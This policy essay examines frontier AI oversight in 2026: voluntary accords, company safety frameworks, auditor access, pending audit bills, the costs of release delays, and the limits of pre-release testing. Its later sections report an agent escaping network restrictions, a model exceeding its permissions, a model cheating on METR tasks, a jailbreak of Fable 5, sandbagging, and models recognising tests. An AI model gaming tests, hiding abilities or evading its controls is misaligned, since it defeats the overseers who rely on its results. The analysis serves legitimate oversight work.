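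Trump and six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It asks for four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company must monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and an internal team must check that the monitoring works. The company must also work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Finally, an independent committee of its board must receive all the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

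The outside auditor and the board committee are real additions, but none of the accord's four layers sets a danger threshold or requires a company to hold back a model, so on that point it commits companies to less than they promised in Seoul. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor or single testing method. A company could hire a small consultancy to look at two of its controls and probably claim to have complied.

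Fewer companies signed than in 2023. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding". In a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta signed, wrote that the accord should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

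The accord has no penalties, but some company promises now have legal force in California. The state's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit this law and the EU's code of practice. The company still writes its own framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the change and gives a reason.

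The table compares this arrangement with the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409, in which the government asks for a month's access to a model (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026).

| | Company commitments with outside auditors | Voluntary government review |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tests | The developer, though auditors may add their own | The government, which keeps its benchmark classified |
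| Who sees the results | The developer and its auditor; the public sees what they publish | Officials, who may share them with the developer |
| Which version is tested | Any version, from early training to the product on sale | A model still in development, for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it |
| Who decides on release | The developer | The developer |
| Who can change the rule | The developer | The president |
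| What follows a breach | Bad publicity, and in California a possible fine | No penalty under the order |

The two systems differ less than their supporters sometimes suggest. In both, the developer makes the final decision on release. A compulsory law such as the American AI Security Act would change the last three rows of the table. Company commitments cover a wider range of versions and let the public learn more, while government review does better on tests that the developer cannot choose or study in advance.

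### How well companies have kept their word

The fullest study of the 2023 promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and used it to score 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about their behaviour. In the published version, OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and the average was 54%, compared with 52% in the first preprint.

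Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. In the preprint, the average score on that commitment was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. This matters for any plan to restrict a dangerous model, because someone who steals the weights could use the model before its release.

The researchers could score only what companies disclosed, so a company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it would get the same zero as one that left them unguarded. The 16 also include companies such as Adobe and Salesforce, which do not compete to build frontier models, so the average probably understates how well the leading developers did. The study does show that in many cases the public could not tell whether a company had kept its promise, which is the problem audits are meant to solve.

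Promises about safety reports are easier to check, because anyone can see whether a report has appeared. Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in March 2025 and published its safety report, called a model card, about three weeks later. It told TechCrunch that it considered the first release experimental. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google said it was keeping them. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

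xAI brought out a draft of its framework in time for the Paris summit, promised a final version within three months and missed its own deadline. It published the framework in August 2025.

Google and OpenAI each avoided a report by deciding what "release" and "frontier" meant. Three weeks is a short delay, and GPT-4.1 may well have added little danger, but a company's promise is weak if the company can decide when it applies and outsiders have no one to appeal to.

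A later dispute tested whether giving company commitments legal force helps. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's new law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity, and the group said the company's framework required extra protections in that case against the model itself misbehaving inside the company. OpenAI replied that those protections applied only when a model could also work by itself for long periods, and that it had no clear evidence this one could. Fortune reported that OpenAI admitted the wording was ambiguous. OpenAI had written that wording, so it was well placed to benefit from the ambiguity. The law did allow an attorney general to investigate the question, though.

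Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause was a bigger change than any late report. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that, under earlier versions of its policy, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the promise in that form. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

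Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and be more open about its decisions. Its main argument for removing the pledge is that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful companies will set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. This may be true, but it was also true in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge, although it could then hope that governments or rivals would adopt similar rules before the pledge took effect.

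OpenAI's framework has a similar escape clause. The company may relax its requirements if a rival releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly and meets other conditions. Both companies' promises are therefore weakest when competition is most intense, which is when outsiders would most want to rely on them. Anthropic draws much the same conclusion, which is one of its reasons for wanting a law that binds everyone.

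### When companies held back without being made to

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public six weeks after its new policy took effect, although neither that policy nor the old pledge required it to. Its written promises were therefore a poor guide to its behavior in this case, which was better than they required.

OpenAI's restraint came later in the year and lasted longer. On 18 August it said it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. This training was meant to prepare models for release and used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. The largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the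 company's new monitoring would require about 20% extra computing.

In September, after an agent got round its network restrictions during training, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved software tools. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

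No American law required OpenAI to make these decisions, and they were expensive. Computing capacity costs a lot even when a company isn't using it as planned, and a developer that cancels a release gives its rivals a chance to win customers.

The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the best single piece of evidence for relying on company commitments and outside auditors. Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber capabilities, so a government review might have measured the model's hacking skill without checking whether it obeyed its limits. OpenAI's own staff were looking for violations of those limits and found them before any customer had the model.

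There are two reasons for caution. OpenAI acted after its agents had caused trouble, when legislators were investigating and another public failure would have been very damaging, and a company under less pressure might be less careful. OpenAI also decided what to pause and what would justify restarting, and nobody outside had the power to check that it did either properly. By 1 December, British testers had published results for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

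### What six auditors can see

Anthropic has gone furthest in letting outsiders watch. Amodei compared the embedded evaluators he promised in September to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had begun receiving access similar to an employee's.

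Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

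Other evaluators get much less. Anthropic is setting up three tiers, and a group in the lowest one carries out a narrow investigation and needs the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. An evaluator in the middle tier gets more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can still ask for redactions. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared trade secrets would leak.

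Critics doubt that METR can do the job. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written a month before the terms were public, argued that METR had too few staff, was too close to Anthropic and had only authority that Anthropic could take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that financial auditors with similar ties would have to step aside.

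Some people who welcomed the arrangement criticized the size of the team. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security consultant Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with documents. He also expects it to find real problems in the areas it reaches but know little about the rest. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the access the best news he had seen all week.

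Both could be right. Six people with access to internal systems can learn things that sixty people with only the finished product would miss, such as an incident that staff discussed but never reported. But they can't rule out other problems at the company, so a clean report from METR should count for less than a critical one.

Independence is harder to fix than staffing. Anthropic sensibly says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally, but Anthropic still chooses the evaluator and can end the arrangement.

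An experiment on pollution suggests how much it can matter how auditors are chosen, paid and checked. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes two years of work with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants had to have audits but chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers then assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a common fund and had others re-check a sample of their work. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited polluted less.

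The Gujarat results suggest that a law on AI audits should settle who picks the auditor, who pays and who re-checks the work. They do not show that METR will go easy on Anthropic, because an AI model is much harder to measure than a chimney's emissions and METR has its reputation to protect. Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits from AAL-1, a time-limited review of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous checking designed to catch a developer that is trying to deceive the auditor. Readers could then tell a quick audit from a thorough one, which they cannot do under the White House accord.

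### Turning audits into law

The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September, which included Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that voluntary openness goes only as far as companies allow. Several bills would give auditors a legal basis for their work. The bills differ mainly in what they regulate.

In Illinois, SB 315 is meant to require outside audits of frontier developers. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, offered developers an incentive instead. The state attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer with a certified model would have gained a defence if someone sued it over injury or damage. The incentive is strong, since a single large lawsuit could cost more than years of audits. It also gives developers a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, so the plan would work only if the attorney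 general withdrew approval from bodies that passed unsafe models.

AB 1405, also in California, would as introduced have required auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. This would give the state a record of auditors and complaints against them, though it wouldn't guarantee good audits.

The FRONTIER Act has the most developed federal plan for private auditors. It grew out of a June discussion draft of a larger package, *The Great American AI Act*, from Rep. Trahan's office, and its sponsors introduced it on 23 July. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes duties that increase with the size of the developer. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and report incidents, and state attorneys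 general could request those reports. The very largest would also have to hire independent verification organisations to continually assess their governance, monitoring and protections.

The Commerce Department would license these organisations, and could presumably refuse a licence to any too close to a developer. That would be a much stronger check than Anthropic's choice of METR. But the developer would still hire its own verifier, so part of the problem seen in Gujarat would remain.

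Lori Trahan's redraft would also expand the reporting of safety incidents, according to Lau and colleagues. The redraft covers the use of AI systems to build their successors, too. Required testing before release would do little about this work, because it takes place inside the company and may never lead to a product. An auditor already working there would be well suited to check it.

In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that every frontier developer publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Anthropic's draft bill follows from that proposal. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research tops $1 billion. These companies would have to test their models for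 serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department.

Outside evaluators would register with the department and regularly review each developer and its models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to report it. Evaluators would therefore have a duty to the government as well as to their client, whereas METR has no duty to the government under its present agreement.

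Stopping a model would take several more steps. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a model already on sale can help an attacker shut down a regional power grid. The evaluator would have three days to tell the Commerce Department. Officials would then have to determine that the danger is foreseeable and near, that it comes from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control, and that it exceeds the bill's threshold of $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured. After that, they would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The developer might well withdraw the model before then, but if it refused, the model could stay on sale until the judge ruled.

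The high bar has an obvious attraction for Anthropic. If the company's account of the June export controls is right, officials would have struggled to prove to a judge that Fable 5 posed a danger on this scale. The draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. These limits serve the legitimate aim of protecting developers from arbitrary decisions, but they would also slow the government's response to a real emergency that an auditor had found.

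It would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If Illinois required stricter audits than Congress did, the state's rules might no longer apply, whereas Trahan's redraft would leave stricter state laws in place. So supporters of the third position still have to agree on whether states may require more than a federal audit law does.

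## The case against holding back a release for review

Under company commitments and outside audits, developers still decide when to release their models. Opponents of any hold want to keep it that way, however much testing officials do. They argue that waiting lets rivals gain ground, including Chinese developers, whose releases American reviewers cannot delay. Many also distrust what officials would do with the power to delay a release.

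The view has influential supporters. In May 2026, Semafor reported that Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the venture capitalist David Sacks, a former White House adviser, had persuaded the administration to call off the first draft of Trump's executive order. They had allies on the National Economic Council and among the vice president's staff. A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) called the draft unnecessary and "just something doomers wanted", meaning people who expect AI to end in disaster.

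The draft was voluntary, so no company would have had to accept the wait these critics objected to. OpenAI supported the draft, according to Semafor, and other companies tried to change its terms. A source in *White House yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* said the industry officials who wanted 14 days of review instead of 90 also asked for the intelligence agencies to lead it, which is surprising if their main fear was government power. Trump signed the order once he felt that enough of the industry accepted 30 days, according to *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*.

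### What a delay costs, in days

A developer's lead over its rivals is now short. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped this index for about a year, until another model overtook it in February 2024. From then to June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

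A review that begins only when a model is otherwise ready delays the release by the review's full length. If the review runs alongside the developer's own tests, it delays the release only by however many days it outlasts them, if any. A reasonable guess for the length of those tests is 42 days, the time between Anthropic's staff getting Mythos Preview and the company announcing it.

| Length of review | Added delay if it starts when the model is ready | Share of a 49-day lead | Added delay beside 42 days of company tests | Share of a 49-day lead |
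|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 14 days | 29% | None | 0% |
| 30 days | 30 days | 61% | None | 0% |
| 60 days | 60 days | 122% | 18 days | 37% |
| 90 days | 90 days | 184% | 48 days | 98% |

The starting date therefore matters at least as much as the length. A 30-day review could erase most of a company's lead or none of it. Running the review alongside the company's own preparations for release assumes that officials can begin with a nearly finished version. If they also want a final week with the finished version to check fixes, the two shorter reviews would each add seven days of delay, and the longer ones would add no more than the table shows.

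How much a delay hurts a company also depends on whether its rivals have to wait. Suppose one company has a model ready on 1 March and a competitor has a better one ready on 19 April, 49 days later. If only the first company submits to a 30-day review, it releases on 31 March and leads for 19 days. If the review takes 60 days, it releases on 30 April and never leads. But if both companies wait 30 days, both releases move back equally and the first company still leads for 49 days. Delay is therefore a stronger argument against a voluntary review that some rivals skip than against a rule that applies to all of them.

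Customers lose time in either case, and some would have used the model to repair software or do research. The loss to the developer is probably smaller than the percentages suggest, because a company doesn't lose its customers the day a rival passes it on an index. A company can also overtake its own model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro beat GPT-5.4 Pro on Epoch AI's scores 49 days after the older model came out.

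### Whether a hold helps China

Trump postponed the May draft partly because he feared it could weaken the country's lead over China. Opponents of holding back releases argue that if Chinese developers release new models while American developers wait, customers abroad will build on Chinese technology and the United States will lose sales and influence.

Since 2023, every model at the top of the capabilities index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. More recent scores show a similar gap. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored 153.2, about the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released six months earlier. The scores are uncertain by several points, so these comparisons are rough.

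A 30-day delay would use up about a seventh of the average gap and a quarter of the smallest. A 90-day delay would use up about two-fifths of the average and three-quarters of the smallest, which would worry people who care about the lead.

But those shares apply to the models that customers can buy. Holding back a release doesn't stop a developer from using the finished model to build the next one, so the American lead in research need not shrink. It could shrink if delayed sales left developers with less money for computing.

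A hold can also slow Chinese rivals, because some of them may be learning from American models. In *distillation*, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic says it has found almost 200 million exchanges with its Claude models in suspected distillation campaigns, according to Fraza's *США обмежують доступ китайських компаній до обчислювальних потужностей для ШІ*, which relays a Reuters report. The accusations named Moonshot and Z.AI, and the Chinese companies denied some of the accusations or did not promptly comment. Nobody can distil a model without access to its answers, so holding a release for a month also delays distillation by a month.

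Access to chips probably matters more than either effect. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department began to require licences for foreign data centres that rent out large amounts of advanced American computing power to companies from countries it considers a security concern. Sources familiar with Z.AI and Moonshot told Reuters that Z.AI's next flagship, GLM-5.5, could slip from late 2026 into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its large models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign computing. These forecasts come from people close to companies that dislike the rules. But even if the delays are only half as long as forecast, chip policy can widen the gap by several times as much as a 30-day review could narrow it.

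### Two lessons from open weights

An American reviewer cannot delay a model that a Chinese company publishes for anyone to download. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*. The average lag for Chinese models is longer, at seven months, perhaps because the four-month figure covers only the most recent period. Epoch AI acknowledges that the true gap between open and closed models is probably wider, since developers sometimes keep their most capable models unreleased.

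Opponents conclude that a hold is futile. If an ability will be free to download within months, they argue, keeping the American version from paying customers mainly punishes people who follow the rules. Zuckerberg made a related argument in a 2024 essay, when Meta was publishing the weights of its Llama models. He wrote that open models are safer because more people can examine them, and that closing American models would not keep them from China, whose spies could steal them. Joe Biden's Commerce Department also advised that year against restricting open weights for the time being, and recommended that the government monitor them for signs of danger.

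Supporters of review look at the same facts and think four months is long enough for many software companies to fix their products. They also point out that only a test before publication can prevent harm, because nobody can recall published weights.

Both arguments are right about some models. If an American company wants to publish a model no more dangerous than one Z.AI has already put online, a hold achieves almost nothing. But if its model can break into well-defended networks and no other open model can, a hold could prevent four months or more of attacks. The useful comparison is therefore between the new model and the best one attackers can already download. Making that comparison requires testing the new model, so opponents of a hold still have a reason to want the test.

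Open-model developers also object to the cost. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House largely left them out when it previewed its unpublished framework. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a memo by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, advises developers to prepare staff for classified evaluations, including some with security clearances. A large developer can easily afford to hire people for this, but a university group can't. A capability threshold would spare most small developers, provided they can find out where it is set.

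### Why Fable 5 disappeared for 19 days

Critics of government power can cite a recent case. Anthropic's own documents show that it switched off Fable 5 three days after launch because of the June export controls. The controls took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality.

The dispute began when Amazon researchers found a way to phrase requests so that Fable 5 identified software flaws its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case, it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the work with other models, some less capable ones found the same flaws, and all eight it tried could write the same demonstration code. The eight included Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which anyone can download.

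Officials described a much worse problem in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. The article gives no test results, while Anthropic at least names the models it compared. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong, though a statement from the centre itself would be better evidence.

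A senior official also accused Anthropic of "recklessness" and of not taking a request to fix the problem seriously. According to the official, Anthropic said its chief executive was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source also said the first call contained no details, only a request to take the model down within 90 minutes.

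Outsiders can't tell which side was ruder, but if officials stopped a product partly because they had lost trust in its maker, their decision depended on the company's manners as well as the model's danger. Several sources also told Fox Business that the government had described the launch as the first test case for the new executive order, which was voluntary.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models. It did so after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said only vaguely that the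 two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

This was the second dispute of the year. In the first, over military use, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued, and the case was still unresolved in early June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The article also quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who warned of "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. He was referring to officials helping to choose who gets a model early, but a power over release dates would be open to the same abuse.

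Supporters of holding back releases for review can reply that neither dispute involved such a rule. Officials used purchasing rules and export law, which they will still have even if Congress never passes a testing bill. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the June directive an escalation in the use of export controls on AI models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) asks for a statutory process instead and argues that if officials recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no developer could release anything.

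Holding back releases for review would still give officials a new way to favour one company over another. A company can fight an export ban because it is public and dramatic, but a slow review looks like ordinary caution. If officials clear one company's model in 10 days and its rival's in 30, the 20-day difference is two-fifths of a typical lead, and the delay will be over before a judge can hear the case. A deadline after which the company may release the model would limit this favouritism, and published standards would make it easier to detect, but neither would prevent it completely.

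### Free speech and trade secrets

American courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people get official permission before they publish, which lawyers call *prior restraint*. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued the government because it required a licence before he could publish an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999. It treated the program's source code as speech and found that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion. The court then withdrew the ruling to hear the case again, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. Those rules were export controls, the same kind of law the Commerce Department used against Fable 5.

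Programmers read source code to understand one another's ideas, which is partly why the panel protected it. A model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read that way. In 2001 another appeals court held that a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs was speech, but that the government could regulate what the program did. Judges could treat a model that breaks into computers the same way. The objection seems strongest when a developer wants to publish its weights along with its research, and weaker when a company is selling access to a service.

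A requirement for review before release might survive in court even if judges treated a model as speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court allowed review before a showing only if the censor decided quickly and went to court to stop a film. The censor then had to prove its case, and a judge had to rule promptly. The Senate draft that would let companies challenge a block in federal court partly meets these conditions. A system of binding recommendations with no appeal would be much easier to challenge in court.

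The danger to trade secrets depends on how officials get access to a model. If they copy it to a government computer, a spy or a dishonest employee could steal it. If they test it on the developer's computers, the weights never leave, but the developer may see test questions that are meant to stay secret. Levi and colleagues note that Executive Order 14409 makes access subject to protections for confidentiality and intellectual property and against insider threats. Federal law also makes it a crime for officials to reveal trade secrets they learn at work, but it offers less protection against a tester who leaves for a rival company and remembers what worked.

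Companies in other industries give regulators trade secrets in return for permission to sell their products. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that the data Monsanto had submitted to register its pesticides could be property, and that the government might owe compensation if it revealed them after promising not to. The Court also held that a company had no such claim if it knew the disclosure rules when it submitted its data. Congress can therefore protect developers by writing a clear promise of confidentiality into the law. Trade secrets justify careful rules about access, but they are a poor reason to forgo review.

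### Acting after release

Opponents of holding back releases would rather punish misuse and limit the damage. Trump's order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The threat of prosecution may deter American criminals but will not deter foreign intelligence services.

Liability puts pressure on developers and lets them decide how long to wait before release, but it works poorly for disasters that cost more than a company owns. Congress faced the same problem with nuclear power, and in 1957 it required reactor operators to buy insurance and capped what they could owe. An insurer would want to inspect a model before covering it, so models might be tested before release without a government reviewer. But insurers price risks from past losses, and they have few to go on for an AI-assisted attack on a power grid.

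Disclosure and incident reporting are less burdensome than review before release because neither delays a launch, and California already requires both. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a report on a new frontier model no later than its release. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. Disclosure helps customers choose and regulators ask questions, but a hospital can do little if it learns that a model is dangerous only on the day of its release. Incident reports help everyone learn from the first failure, but a company can report only the incidents it notices.

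After the Fable 5 affair, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. An agreed scale would give officials a standard for stepping in after a release, which they lacked in June. It would be more convincing if it were written by someone other than the companies officials would use it to judge.

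Stronger cyber defence would help most, because it works against foreign and open-weight models as well as American ones. The June order told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws, confirms which are real, and helps decide which repairs to send out first. Defenders still need time to install the repairs. Project Glasswing, which gave some of them that time, was also a hold, although the company chose it and decided how long it would last.

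## What a test before release can and cannot show

People on all four sides of the debate need test results they can trust. Officials with a veto would use the results to decide which models to block, officials without one would use them to ask for repairs, and auditors would compare them with what a company had promised. Opponents of a hold depend on the results less, but they still want to know how a new model compares with the ones attackers can already download. Several accidents in 2026 happened before release, although any rule that takes effect at release assumes that the danger begins then.

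### Success proves more than failure

A test can show that a model has a dangerous capability. If a model breaks into a simulated network, testers know it can break into that network, at least with the tools it had. If it fails, it may only have needed a better prompt, better tools or more time. Testers cannot show that it lacks the ability, because they cannot rule out every method an attacker might try.

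Repeating the test only reduces the chance that a model failed through bad luck. If a model fails all 100 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 3.6%, based on the same kind of exact 95% interval used above for UK AISI's network tests. At that rate, someone who made another 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. The calculation assumes that the attacker works under the same limits as the testers, but a larger computing budget can raise a model's score.

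Test results for GPT-6 Astra show that a model's failure may be weak evidence of what it can do a few months later. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, concluded that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but that this ability did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. On 1 December, UK AISI reported that the same model had taken over a hardened simulated network in every run it completed.

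The tests were different, so the two results do not contradict each other. AISI's network had no human defenders, and Help Net Security reports that a Windows feature that protects stored passwords worked badly in the simulation, so the institute turned it off. Still, a bank that read only Irregular's report might reasonably have felt safe from Astra behind good defences. The result also surprised AISI, which had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

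A model might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Giving it more attempts doesn't prevent this, because it can hold back every time. AISI has evaluated ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

A success can therefore justify action by itself if the task resembles one an attacker would want to do. A failure supports a release only as part of a larger argument, and a developer who relies on a failure should have to show how hard the testers tried.

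### Models that recognise a test

Even a model that isn't holding back may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. It is easiest to spot when the model mentions the test in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run.

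Suppose, for illustration, that a model breaks its rules in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20.6% of tests, testers will see it break the rules in about 7.9% of runs, which is a tolerable underestimate. If it recognises 95% of tests, they will see violations in only 0.5% of runs and may well conclude that the model is safe. The rise in the recognition rate therefore matters more than the level it had reached in 2025. The rate at which models write that they recognise a test is also a minimum, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

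Models have plenty of clues that they are being tested. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which it put an open-source agent inside a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. In its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI names evaluation awareness as a limit on what its own tests of the model's behaviour can show.

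A model's awareness that it is being tested is a bigger problem for tests of whether it obeys its instructions than for tests of ability, provided it tries its best on the ability tests. A careful but untrustworthy model would behave well while it was being observed. Many models that notice a test might act the same way regardless, but officials deciding on a release should want to know how often the model recognised the tests and whether it behaved better when it did.

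### One model, three scores

A model can also reach the required result by breaking the rules of the task, and its score is then weak evidence of the skill the testers wanted to measure. METR (2026) encountered this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of software task at which the model succeeds half the time. Its staff estimate a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person. A model with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person ten hours, though the model may finish much faster.

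GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test or uses a method the task forbids. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts.

| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
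| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range the tests can measure |

In working time, the estimates range from about a day and a half to nearly seven weeks. The middle interval is very wide, with an upper end of more than five years, because excluding the cheating left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative.

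Counting an attempt as a failure because the model cheated can make the model look weaker than it is, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success gives the model credit for a skill other than the one being tested. METR concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measurement.

METR still judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals and could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published two weeks later, likewise put the model below the company's High threshold for AI that improves itself. That judgement seems reasonable, but METR's own measurement did little to support it.

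Suppose a law had required a longer review for any model with a horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would have been exempt under METR's usual method but would have needed the review under either of the others. Lawmakers writing such a rule need to specify in advance how to count cheating, or the developer and the government will each argue for the method that suits them.

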